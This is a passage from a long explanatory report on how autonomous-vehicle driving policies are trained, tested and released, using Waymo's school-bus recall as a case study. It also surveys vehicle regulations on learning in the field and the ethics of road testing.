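The companion paper, *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), reports notable fuel savings even when few cars use the controller. According to BrainAI Pro, savings in simulation reached 20% across all road users in the heaviest congestion, with fewer than 5% of cars using the controller. BrainAI Pro also reports energy savings of 15 to 20% around the controlled cars on the highway. The difference between these figures does not measure the sim-to-real gap, because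 the first covers all the traffic and the second only the traffic near the controlled cars. Nobody can run the same rush hour both with and without the controllers, and a third-party summary is weak evidence for the size of the effect.

The test shows that a policy can explore freely in simulation and then do a limited job on a public road without exploring there. A policy that also steers through city traffic depends much more on how other people react. Xiaomi has put DriveRL on a small fleet and demonstrated it on a crowded urban road. For this version, it enabled self-play, because replayed and rule-based traffic does not respond as real drivers do, and added recorded errors from the car's own sensors to the training data. *DriveZero* gives no mileage, takeover rate or crash rate for the fleet, so the demonstration cannot show how much of the policy's simulated performance carried over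 to the road.

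## How deployed driving systems learn and are updated

Companies deploy a policy trained in simulation as a software release, and its weights stay fixed until the next release. By Waymo's and Tesla's accounts, reinforcement learning happens during training, and cars on the road only run the trained policy. This keeps random actions out of traffic, but a release can still contain behaviour that testing missed. In autumn 2025, an update led Waymo's cars to drive past stopped school buses.

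### From a logged event to a new release

Suppose a robotaxi has to brake hard because a cyclist swings out around a parked van. Nobody is hurt, but the car should have slowed earlier. The car's computer saves the sensor data and the path it had planned. Waymo's automated critic searches for events like this in the millions of miles that the fleet drives each week, and riders and residents report others. Engineers then look for the cause, because a car that detected the cyclist late needs a different correction from one that predicted he would ride straight.

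Waymo then generates a better response, in this case slowing down earlier, and retrains the policy on it. The company trains "teacher" networks that are too big to run in a car, then trains a smaller "student" network to imitate them and installs the student in its cars. The student has different weights from its teachers, so engineers have to test the student itself. Most of Waymo's driving data now comes from its driverless cars, so each new policy learns largely from situations that earlier versions got into.

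Developers then test the new version, or release candidate, in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria that Waymo uses to decide whether to approve a candidate. One uses a benchmark, such as a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road, to judge how well the candidate avoids collisions that other road users start. For another, Waymo predicts collisions per million miles from real and simulated events, and checks whether the candidate does worse than earlier releases. Separate criteria cover obeying traffic rules and stopping unnecessarily. Waymo approves candidates at discrete points in time, and each approval applies to one specified combination of hardware and software, so the procedure assumes a frozen policy. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) adds that the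 company uses the same analysis for safety-relevant updates as for new cities and vehicles, and later compares its predictions with what happened on the road.

In a staged release, the company installs the approved version on some cars first, then on the rest if nothing goes wrong. If something does go wrong, the company can roll back the update by reinstalling the previous version.

| Step | Do the weights change? | Can a new action reach public traffic? |
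|---|---|---|
| Logging and diagnosis | No | No |
| Retraining | Yes | No |
| Simulation tests | No | No |
| Track tests | No | No |
| Public-road tests with a safety driver | No | Yes, for the first time |
| Staged release without a safety driver | No | Yes, in part of the fleet |
| Full release and monitoring | No | Yes, in the whole fleet |
| Rollback | The old weights return | The old actions return |

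If a candidate version fails a test, engineers can retrain it, but they then have to test the new version. Rolling back to an earlier version restores any faults the newer one had fixed, and it cannot undo harm. Srikanth Thirumalai of Waymo makes the point about harm in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), contrasting driving with software that a user can refresh after an error.

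Favarò and colleagues leave out Waymo's targets and numerical benchmarks, arguing that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. Outsiders can therefore learn from these criteria what kinds of evidence Waymo considers, but not what result would stop a release. The testing company TÜV SÜD has audited how Waymo manages its safety case, the structured argument that its system is safe enough. According to a Waymo statement quoted in CleanTechnica's *Safety Audit of Waymo Comes to Some Surprising Findings* (2025), the audit confirmed that the programme follows industry guidance and an international standard. That is evidence of an orderly process, but such a process can still approve a faulty release. The article appeared on 13 November, while Waymo was still installing its school bus fix.

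### Checks that share a model with the driver

Waymo's cars also have an action filter of the kind described earlier. Waymo calls it an independent validation layer and says it monitors every trajectory the driving software proposes. If a trajectory breaks a physical limit or a traffic law, or risks a collision, the layer is supposed to act as a "hard backstop".

The case for a fixed filter was that engineers can verify it once and leave it alone. Waymo's layer is itself based on AI and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so engineers would have to retest any learned part after retraining it. It's also unclear how independent the layer is of the driving model. Waymo lists signals for validating trajectories among the driving model's outputs. If the layer relied only on those signals, it could also miss a pedestrian whom the model had missed. Waymo does not explain in its posts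 what other information the layer receives.

Waymo wants a strong critic so that the driving software isn't "grading its own homework", but it builds the driver, the critic and the simulator from the same underlying model. An improvement to that model can benefit all three, but an error could also spread to all three. If the model misread a temporary road sign, the car might disobey the sign, the simulator might show no bad consequence and the critic might flag nothing. Reports from people outside the company are valuable because they don't depend on that model.

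### Where companies use reinforcement learning

Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a system that the driver must supervise. The notes for version 14.3.4, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026), list an upgrade to the "Reinforcement Learning (RL) stage of training", so this reinforcement learning takes place before release. On an earlier earnings call, Tesla described a simulator that generates realistic video and supports "a very powerful reinforcement learning loop". The quotation is second-hand, from The Captain's post *AI driver learns in simulated environments* on an investors' forum.

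Tesla also releases its software in stages. Version 14.3 went to employees first, according to Quartz's *Is Tesla's FSD v14.3 ready for a wider rollout this week*. Electrek's *Tesla releases FSD v14, first major update in a year* (2025) describes a gap of almost a year between significant updates for customers, during which the fleet could still collect data.

In its release notes for version 14.3.4, Tesla wrote that it had reduced "minor tailgating behaviors". An owner can infer from this entry that the car used to follow too closely and will now drive differently, but not how often the car tailgated or how Tesla tested the change.

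Nvidia supplies tools for the same kind of development. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* presents a world model, trained on 21,000 hours of driving scenarios, that generates camera images in response to a policy's actions. Its stated purpose is to evaluate policies safely in rare situations. PlusAI and Xiaomi also do their trial and error in simulation. The production cars that Ren and colleagues studied only sent back recordings.

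In all these accounts, the cars collect data and run the finished policy, while the learning takes place elsewhere. Blog posts and release notes are incomplete evidence, since a company could adapt a small component on board without announcing it. But the companies' explanations of how they improve their driving do not depend on learning in the car.

### Shadow mode and its blind spot

Before a new policy controls a car, a developer can run it in shadow mode. The policy receives live sensor data and chooses actions, but a human or the current software does the driving. Afterwards, engineers compare the two sets of choices, for example by calculating how often they differ by more than a threshold τ:

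$$D = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[\,|\pi_{\text{new}}(s_t) - a_t| > \tau\,\big]$$

Here *a* is the action the car took, and the bracketed condition counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. If the choices differ in one decision out of 10,000, a car making ten decisions a second produces 3.6 disagreements an hour. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day would produce 36,000 a day, too many for people to review without software to sort them.

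When a new policy running in shadow mode disagrees with the current software, the recording does not show which choice was better. Suppose a car is waiting to turn across the opposite lane, and an approaching car is 40 metres away at 12 m/s. The new policy would turn now, while the current software waits. The recording shows the other car arriving 3.3 seconds later at a constant speed. It cannot show whether that driver would have braked, sped up or failed to notice the turn, because the turn never happened. Driving more miles in shadow mode does not help, because the new policy never controls the car. Engineers can continue the scene in simulation, but the result then depends on how the simulated driver behaves. Waymo's objection to replayed traffic applies here too.

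Shadow mode also hides errors that build up. Suppose a new policy steers slightly too far right, accelerating the car sideways at 0.1 m/s². If it were driving and did not correct itself, the car would be 1.25 metres off course after five seconds. In shadow mode, the current software keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so the new policy makes every decision from a good position, and the recording contains only a series of tiny disagreements between the two.

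The method works much better for mistakes that don't depend on how other people react. If a new policy chose to pass a school bus with its stop sign out, the recording would be enough to show the mistake, provided that the cars had met enough school buses and someone had reviewed the disagreements.

### What can adapt on the car

A frozen policy can still receive new information. Waymo treats its detailed maps as another input alongside the sensors and updates them continuously. When a new map marks a lane as closed, the car takes a different route without any change to its weights.

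Calibration is another common kind of adaptation. If a knock turns a camera by half a degree, the software will misplace an object 50 metres away by 44 centimetres. The car can correct this while driving by comparing where it expected to see fixed objects with where they appear:

$$\hat\theta \leftarrow \hat\theta + k\,(\theta_{\text{measured}} - \hat\theta)$$

θ̂ is the current estimate of the camera's angle, and *k* sets how much of the difference to correct at once. The angle has a true value that the car can measure during ordinary driving, so it doesn't need to swerve to find out. Engineers can also limit the correction to a few degrees and take the car out of service if it needs more.

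Comfort settings let a passenger choose between behaviours, such as following the car in front at 2 or 2.5 seconds. If the developer has tested every option, this choice introduces no untested behaviour. By contrast, software that shortened the gap by itself until passengers stopped complaining would be trying actions on the drivers around it to learn from the result.

Any of these adaptations could cause harm. A wrong map can send a car into a closed road, and a bad calibration affects everything the policy does. But engineers can check a map or a calibrated angle against the real world before the car relies on it, whereas they can fully test an exploratory manoeuvre only by carrying it out among people who may react.

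### How a Waymo update led cars past school buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign while children get on or off, and other drivers generally have to stop and wait. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo produced a release that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path. The feature had not caused this before the release.

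Waymo set out the sequence of events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which American manufacturers notify the regulator of a safety defect:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the release containing the fault |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly |
| 22 September | First known case: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on too early |
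| 25 September to 14 November | Cars receive 12 citations related to the fault |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee approves an urgent fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

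When Waymo filed the recall, every car already had the new software, and none had to go to a workshop. Waymo reported no collisions related to the fault and said that the cars could still detect and avoid people. The fault still put children at risk. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that a car in Austin, Texas, stopped briefly and then proceeded while a student was crossing the street.

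The recall report does not mention the validation layer. If the layer was active on these cars, it failed to block trajectories that broke a traffic law, perhaps because its representation of the situation was wrong in the same way as the driving software's.

A fault like this can easily go unnoticed in a staged release. Suppose 100 cars run a new version for one school week and each meets one stopped school bus a day, for a total of 500 encounters. If the fault appears in one encounter out of 5,000, there is a 90% chance that it won't appear that week. Once all 3,067 cars have the software, it would appear about three times a week.

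Monitoring worked better than the staged release. Waymo's own monitoring found the 22 September event, which had not led to a citation, but the company only later recognised it as the first known case. The first cars received the fix 44 days after that event and the last after 56. Waymo's chronology includes no rollback before the fix. The behaviour first appeared with the August release, so the previous version should have been free of it, but reinstalling that version would also have undone the release's other changes.

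### Violations after the fix

NHTSA began investigating on 17 October after media reports about a car in Atlanta, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The car had come out of a side street and turned around the front of a bus, close to children who were getting off.

FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that cameras on the buses recorded 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, a count that did not depend on Waymo. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, so some of the 19 may have had other causes. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025 onwards, a period that began before the faulty release existed.

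On 20 November, the Austin school district told Waymo that its cars had illegally passed school buses five times since 5 November, when the company wrote that updates were in place (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). These five violations are weak evidence that the updates didn't work. They appear to be among the 19 recorded by 14 November, when Waymo was still updating the fleet, so the cars involved may have been running the old software.

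Later events are harder to explain that way. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two cars. If each car approached a bus every two minutes, the test produced 240 encounters. By the rule of three, 240 encounters without a violation would show only, with 95% confidence, that the cars illegally pass fewer than one bus in 80. According to the district's transport director, two or three more violations followed the test, and the total reached 24 by mid-January.

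On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a bus that was picking up children in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what happened next. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. Retraining the driving policy might not have removed the cause of this error. The behaviour of a deployed system also depends on its remote assistants, and a test of the network alone would miss their mistakes.

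On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal review of whether the recall had solved the problem. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. The fix therefore did not end the violations, but it may still have reduced their frequency, because the period after it was much longer than the period before. If 40% of the incidents came in the two months before the fix and 60% in eight school months after it, the monthly number would have fallen by more than 60%.

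Comparing Waymo's cars fairly with human drivers requires knowing how often the cars met a stopped school bus. Drivers of all kinds illegally pass Austin's school buses a little over 7,000 times a year, and five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. Waymo said that its update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for the number of encounters, which cars had received each change, and whether Waymo had withdrawn the old version. But in the public summary of its new review, NHTSA marked even the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo replied that it has received no citations since March,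 according to the same article. This is encouraging, but a citation usually requires a camera or a witness, so the number of violations could be higher.

### How far a release is an experiment on the public

The school bus case supports the claim that every release is partly an experiment on the public. Waymo learned from cars in traffic how its August release behaved near school buses, and evidence on whether the fix worked is also coming from cars in traffic. Waymo argues that driving without a human reveals situations that simulation and supervised driving can hide.

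A software release still differs from free exploration. The cars passed school buses because the software wrongly judged this to be the best action, not to see what would happen, and engineers traced that judgement to a specific change within weeks. A random action doesn't result from an error that engineers can correct, and the next one may happen anywhere. However, a frozen policy keeps repeating its mistake, while a car that passed one bus at random would probably stop for the next.

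A company can also limit the public's exposure to a fault by restricting where its cars drive before it has a fix. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded section of a 40 mph road. That day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places where this was likely to happen again, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles and software dating back to March 2022, so the fault did not come from a recent update. In June, Waymo restricted freeway driving because its software could let cars enter closed construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). In both cases, engineers were still working on the final remedy when Waymo reported the defect.

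Austin's school district had asked for the same kind of protection in November 2025. It wanted Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it would comply. Waymo refused the request, according to the district's transport director. The restriction would have taken its cars off the road for just over eight hours a day, including both rush hours, and lost the company far more business than avoiding flooded roads.

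## What vehicle regulations say about learning on the road

NHTSA could respond to Waymo's school bus fault only after the faulty software was on the road, because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The European Union and many other countries approve a vehicle's design before anyone can sell it. Their rules restrict learning in the field indirectly, because an authority approves a particular version of the software, and a car that retrained itself would keep replacing that version with ones nobody had assessed. Separate rules for development vehicles can permit a supervised trial on public roads.

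### Two UN texts adopted in June 2026

WP.29, the United Nations forum that writes international vehicle rules, adopted two texts on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes countries without an approval system, such as the United States.

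No. 185 is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the agreement's members that the regulation would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them objected by 30 January 2027. It would take effect on adoption, except in countries that have objected or chosen not to apply it yet. At the time of the vote, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put the expected wait at about a month, but the six-month objection period rules that out for No. 185. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) predicts that the EU will soon add the regulation to its approval rules. Manufacturers would then need approval under it to sell vehicles at level 3 or above in the EU.

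The GTR does not bind manufacturers until a country puts it into national law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a country that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley Austin says that the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations, but that the GTR could still influence what American regulators consider good evidence.

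### What a manufacturer would have to prove

Both texts rely more on a manufacturer's safety processes, safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. A co-chair of the group that drafted them explained this to WP.29 in March 2026, according to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The January 2026 draft of the GTR gives the details, although WP.29 still had to settle some wording before the vote.

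Under that draft, a manufacturer needs a safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life, with regular audits. It has to test the driving system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that its simulation tools are credible. It then has to use this evidence in a safety case to argue that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Authorities can ask for demonstrations or further tests before they accept the safety case.

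The draft also requires the system to obey traffic rules, to cause no collisions and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the American car industry, objects that no driving system can comply with an absolute ban on causing collisions, and would prefer a ban on unreasonable risk. A car that explores freely would probably violate either ban, because its random actions alone could cause far more crashes than a human driver does.

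In theory, a manufacturer could seek approval for a frozen policy that adds small variations to its driving. The safety case would have to cover those variations, and a verified filter could support it. Learning from the results is harder to accommodate, because learning changes the policy and the evidence in the safety case comes from the version the manufacturer tested.

Once vehicles are in use, the manufacturer must promptly notify authorities of critical events and report regularly on broader trends. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, supports this and argues that safety claims must remain valid through software updates. The Alliance worries that extensive paperwork could "freeze specifications" and slow improvement. It also wants manufacturers to be able to make small changes to an operational design domain without full recertification. The two organisations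 disagree about how much evidence each release should need, but neither proposes letting the policy change between releases.

### When retraining creates a new version

UN Regulation No. 156 governs software updates. It requires a manufacturer to keep track of the software on each vehicle type and to check whether an update affects anything the authorities have approved. If it does, the manufacturer needs their approval before installing it.

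GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) records a UN debate in which the expert from OICA, the international carmakers' association, agreed that a new version of approved AI software needs approval before deployment. The expert from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, added that developers would have to freeze and test the new version first. GlobalAutoRegs' *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023) reports that in 2023 the ITU's expert praised a paper by OICA and the parts suppliers' association CLEPA for describing the same sequence of development, testing, freezing and deployment.

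A further problem arises when each car learns from its own trips, because every car then ends up with its own version of the policy. A company that retrains the policy centrally can give every car the same new version. In 2021, CLEPA's expert named continuous learning in individual vehicles as an issue that regulators still had to address (GlobalAutoRegs, *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles*, 2021).

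WP.29 partly addressed learning on the road in guidance adopted in June 2024. Updates from AI functions should not "significantly modify" certified functions unless the manufacturer resumes certification, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024). This wording allows minor adjustments, such as correcting a camera's angle. It leaves less room for changes to a driving policy, because a manufacturer would struggle to show that a small change to the weights had only small effects. The guidance is not binding. Its drafters first called it a resolution but dropped that label because the text was not mature enough.

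A UN working group on AI has since drafted a more direct statement, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The draft defines continuous learning as incremental training during operation and states that, in regulated safety systems, learning "does not occur as incremental training in the field". Retraining produces a new version, which the manufacturer must validate, verify and have assessed again before release under Regulation No. 156.

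Read literally, the sentence describes current practice and does not forbid anything. It may also change before the group submits its document to WP.29, planned for June 2027. In June 2026, the American carmakers' group AAPC asked for neutral, factual wording that would not pre-empt future rules. The American government's expert marked some parts as outside the group's remit and bracketed others until the government had consulted internally, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

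If authorities treated every retrained policy as a new version, learning in the field would be unworkable. Kendall and colleagues' car went through 35 episodes in 37 minutes and updated its network after most of them, so it would have needed a new assessment about once a minute. A fleet that updated its shared policy every night would produce 30 versions during a 30-day assessment. Assessments could take even longer, since the Alliance points out that the draft GTR sets no deadline for them.

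The International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental organisation with 69 member countries, leaves more room for systems that keep learning. In *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), the ITF asks public authorities to guarantee that AI systems are sufficiently explainable, "even more so when self-learning AI tools are used". The phrase could also cover tools that learn only during development, so it is weak evidence that the ITF expects cars to learn in traffic. The ITF also recommends that authorities keep updating and randomising their test scenarios, so that manufacturers cannot design a car to pass a known set. If a car kept learning, authorities would have to repeat these tests after each change. The ITF's recommendations to governments are not legally binding.

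In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that authorities check how a manufacturer manages its data, model development, validation and changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. They would then not need to re-approve each updated model. This could make frequent releases practical, but the manufacturer would still have to validate each one, and a day of fleet driving supports only weak claims about safety. The proposal is so far only a presentation to the working group.

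In the same month, Japan asked the UN group on automated driving to consider whether end-to-end systems, in which one AI model performs the whole driving task, need rules of their own. Japan is concerned that investigators may be unable to reproduce such a system's behaviour or find the cause of a crash. Learning in the field would make this harder, because investigators would also need the exact weights the car was using at the time of the crash. Any resulting amendments are probably some way off, as the group has asked for a mandate to amend No. 185 and the GTR with final drafts due by January 2029.

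### The European Union's approval rules

The EU has had binding rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* allows manufacturers to obtain approval for vehicles that operate in a predefined area, travel a fixed route between two hubs or park themselves. Member states keep the right to regulate how these vehicles operate in traffic.

The regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. This leaves some room for exploration if the car otherwise drives very safely. Suppose its ordinary driving causes a fifth as many crashes as human driving. Exploration could then add up to four-fifths of the human crash rate. In the earlier example, where one decision in a thousand is random, the car would stay within this limit only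 if fewer than about one random action in 790,000 caused a crash. The manufacturer would have to demonstrate this before approval.

Learning separately in each car also fits badly with how the regulation identifies software and vehicles. The manufacturer gives the approved software an identification number. Vehicles belong to the same type only if they do not differ in essential aspects, such as the design and characteristics of the driving system. If each car retrained itself, its software would no longer match the approved version, and the cars would gradually diverge. The definition of a vehicle type does not settle whether a change in weights alone is an essential difference, so an authority would have to decide.

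EU rules make no allowance for even a minor bump while a self-parking car learns, though car parks might seem a good place to begin because vehicles move slowly there. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added the technical rules needed to approve self-parking cars in unlimited numbers. Until then, EU law had limited each type of fully automated vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year. The new rules cap the speed at 30 km/h and require the car to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path.

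UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers systems that a driver must supervise, has its own requirements for identifying software and modifying an approved vehicle, so a manufacturer could not avoid these controls by calling its system driver assistance. A UN proposal from 2026 would add provisions on software identification and updates to 13 regulations, including those on brakes and steering.

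The EU's AI Act of 2024 affects vehicles mostly through these approval rules. Most of its duties for high-risk AI do not apply directly to vehicles that need type approval, but the Commission must take many of them into account when it writes new vehicle legislation. One such duty requires developers of systems that keep learning after sale to limit the risk that biased outputs distort later learning. The Act therefore allows for continued learning in general, but a car that learned this way would still need vehicle approval.

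### China, the United States and Britain

China published its mandatory standard for level 3 and level 4 systems, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative told the UN that its national rules build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions.

In April 2025, China's industry ministry restricted public beta testing, in which customers try out unfinished software. It told carmakers that they could no longer test and improve driver-assistance features through remote updates to customers' cars without approval. The restriction applies even if the software stays fixed between updates, so it goes further than a rule against cars learning on the road.

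The United States has no federal safety standard specifically for automated driving systems. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the general standards, and NHTSA can act if a vehicle has a safety defect. Manufacturers do not need NHTSA's approval for a retrained policy, so Waymo's decision to freeze its policy between releases is part of its own safety process.

NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and level 2 systems. In 2026, it sought to renew this requirement for three years in a simplified form. Consumer Reports wants companies to report miles driven as well, because regulators cannot judge a system's safety from crash counts alone. Mileage would matter even more for a learning fleet, because regulators would need it for each version of the system.

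NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until 31 July 2027. The planned topics include safety cases and improvements after deployment. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would replace differing state rules with a clearer federal framework.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a system for authorising vehicles as self-driving, which the government plans to have fully running in 2027. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, must take responsibility for each authorised vehicle. The Act aims for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government can suspend or withdraw an authorisation, so a car that learned to drive less safely could lose its legal status as self-driving.

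The table gives the legal status of the main texts in early December 2026.

| Text | Status | What it means for learning in the field |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 156 | Binding in countries that apply it | Updates that affect approved functions need approval first |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, amended in 2026 | Binding | Approval covers identified software and requires no more risk than manual driving |
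| UN Regulation No. 185 | Adopted by WP.29, open to objections until 30 January 2027 | Will require a safety case and monitoring |
| GTR No. 26 | Adopted, but needs national legislation | Same approach as No. 185 |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | Published, applies to new types from July 2027 | Sets mandatory requirements for levels 3 and 4 |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Enacted, not yet fully in operation | The government can withdraw an authorisation |
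| UN considerations on AI (2024) | Guidance | Significant changes need renewed certification |
| UN guide to interpreting No. 185 and the GTR | Draft, possible adoption in March 2027 | Will help authorities apply the requirements consistently |
| UN reference document on AI | Draft, due in June 2027 | Describes retraining as producing a new version |
| NHTSA's updated guidance | In preparation, voluntary | Will advise on safety cases and later improvements |

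The timetable for the interpretation guide comes from GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

### Where a supervised trial could take place

Approval rules mainly concern vehicles that manufacturers sell or put into service. A developer that wants to train a prototype on the road usually needs permission to test it rather than approval. The Alliance notes that permits, liability and the duties of safety drivers differ between states in the United States. It also complains that the draft GTR does not clearly separate development tests from tests that validate a finished system. A learning trial is a development test, because the driving policy is still changing.

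Learning on public roads may be possible under California's rules for testing automated vehicles with a driver. The manufacturer needs a state permit and $5 million in insurance or equivalent cover. The test driver must complete training, sit in the driver's seat, monitor the car and be able to take over immediately. The manufacturer must also have tested the vehicle under controlled conditions and reasonably concluded that it is safe for the roads it will use.

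That last condition would rule out starting from random weights on a public street, as Kendall and colleagues did on a private road. A policy that had already learned in simulation and that tried only small variations behind a filter would be much more likely to meet it. The manufacturer would still have to explain why its conclusion about safety remained reasonable after each update. It could support that explanation by limiting how far the policy may change before the car returns to the test track.

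Britain is more permissive about where trials may take place. Government guidance allows them on any public road if a driver or operator is ready and able to take control and the vehicle is roadworthy and insured. Traffic law applies throughout the trial, so a car that runs a red light while exploring still breaks the law.

In the EU, vehicle approval is optional for prototypes that a manufacturer has built for a specific test programme and operates under its own responsibility. National authorities decide whether and where these prototypes may drive, so a supervised learning trial could be lawful in one member state but not in another.

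Learning on the road faces the fewest legal obstacles in customers' level 2 cars in the United States. California's permits for automated vehicles cover only levels 3 to 5, and manufacturers do not need federal approval before changing a driver-assistance system. If a company let these cars learn as customers drove them, the owners would in effect become safety drivers, without the training that California requires of test drivers. NHTSA could order a recall if the cars became dangerous, but it might find out only from crash reports or complaints.

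## Whether other road users may be exposed to a learning system

The owner of a car that learns while it drives could agree to take part, but a cyclist riding next to it has no such choice and probably wouldn't know that the car was learning. Defenders of road testing reply that drivers already put strangers at risk without asking them, and that better driving systems will save lives. These replies make a good case for releasing a system that drives more safely than people do, but a much weaker one for a car that deliberately takes actions it rates as worse.

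### Consent

After Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, a campaigner from the American group Consumer Watchdog said that companies were using people as "human guinea pigs" (Planetizen, *The Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, 2018). *Mutual Benefit* (Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues, 2024) develops this complaint using the Belmont Report, the statement of principles behind American rules on research with human subjects. It argues that road testing fits those rules' definition of research, which is a systematic investigation designed to contribute to general knowledge. The rules don't legally bind most developers, because they cover federally funded research, but testing raises the same ethical problem whoever pays for it.

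The Belmont Report's principle of respect for persons normally requires informed consent. A passenger can give it before getting into the car, but a developer cannot ask everyone the car will pass. Medical researchers have a similar problem with unconscious patients in emergencies. American rules allow an ethics board to approve such studies case by case, on conditions that include consulting the community and publishing the results. Goedicke and colleagues suggest that public authorities could consent on a community's behalf in much the same way, as long as developers share enough data for the authorities to know what they are agreeing to.

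A city could give informed consent to some kinds of exploration, such as a car varying its following gap between 2 and 2.5 seconds. With free exploration, nothing limits the car's actions, so the developer could not tell the city which ones it might try. The medical comparison also makes the developer's case look stronger than it is, since an unconscious patient may benefit from the treatment, while a cyclist gains nothing from a car's experimental swerve.

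Goedicke and colleagues draw on two further principles. Beneficence requires researchers to minimize harm, which counts against testing on a street if the same lesson could be learned in a simulator. Justice requires a fair division of burdens and benefits, but people near the test cars bear the risk while the company gets most of the knowledge. Goedicke and colleagues want companies to share safety data, partly as compensation and partly so that competitors don't repeat dangerous tests.

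The standard reply is that all road use imposes risks without consent. In RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Nidhi Kalra points out that people accept a risk every time they get into a car because they think the journey is worth it. That describes drivers and passengers better than a child on the pavement. Still, a rule against endangering others without their individual consent would ban ordinary driving, so lack of consent alone cannot rule out testing.

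It is better to ask what makes some unconsented risks fair. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) sets out questions from the philosopher Hansson, including whether the people at risk benefit from the risk, have a say in it and can find out about it, and whether the person who decides profits from their exposure. Ordinary driving does fairly well on these questions. Most people endangered by traffic also use the roads to travel or receive goods, and they know roughly how dangerous cars are. But a company that lets its cars explore makes the decision and keeps much of the profit, and few of the people nearby know that the cars are exploring.

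Road users also expect each other to take care. Someone who accepts that drivers sometimes misjudge a gap has not accepted that they may swerve to see what happens. The reply that people already accept risks from each other therefore covers the mistakes a system makes when it takes the action it estimates to be best, but not the actions it takes at random.

### The standard of care

Under medical ethics, researchers must normally give every subject the best proven treatment, and may test a new one instead only if the evidence suggests that it will be at least as good. *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public* (Millar and Heppner, 2023) proposes applying this rule to road tests. It argues that in Uber's Tempe tests, Volvo's emergency braking was the equivalent of the proven treatment, and that Uber denied it to everyone near the car by switching it off.

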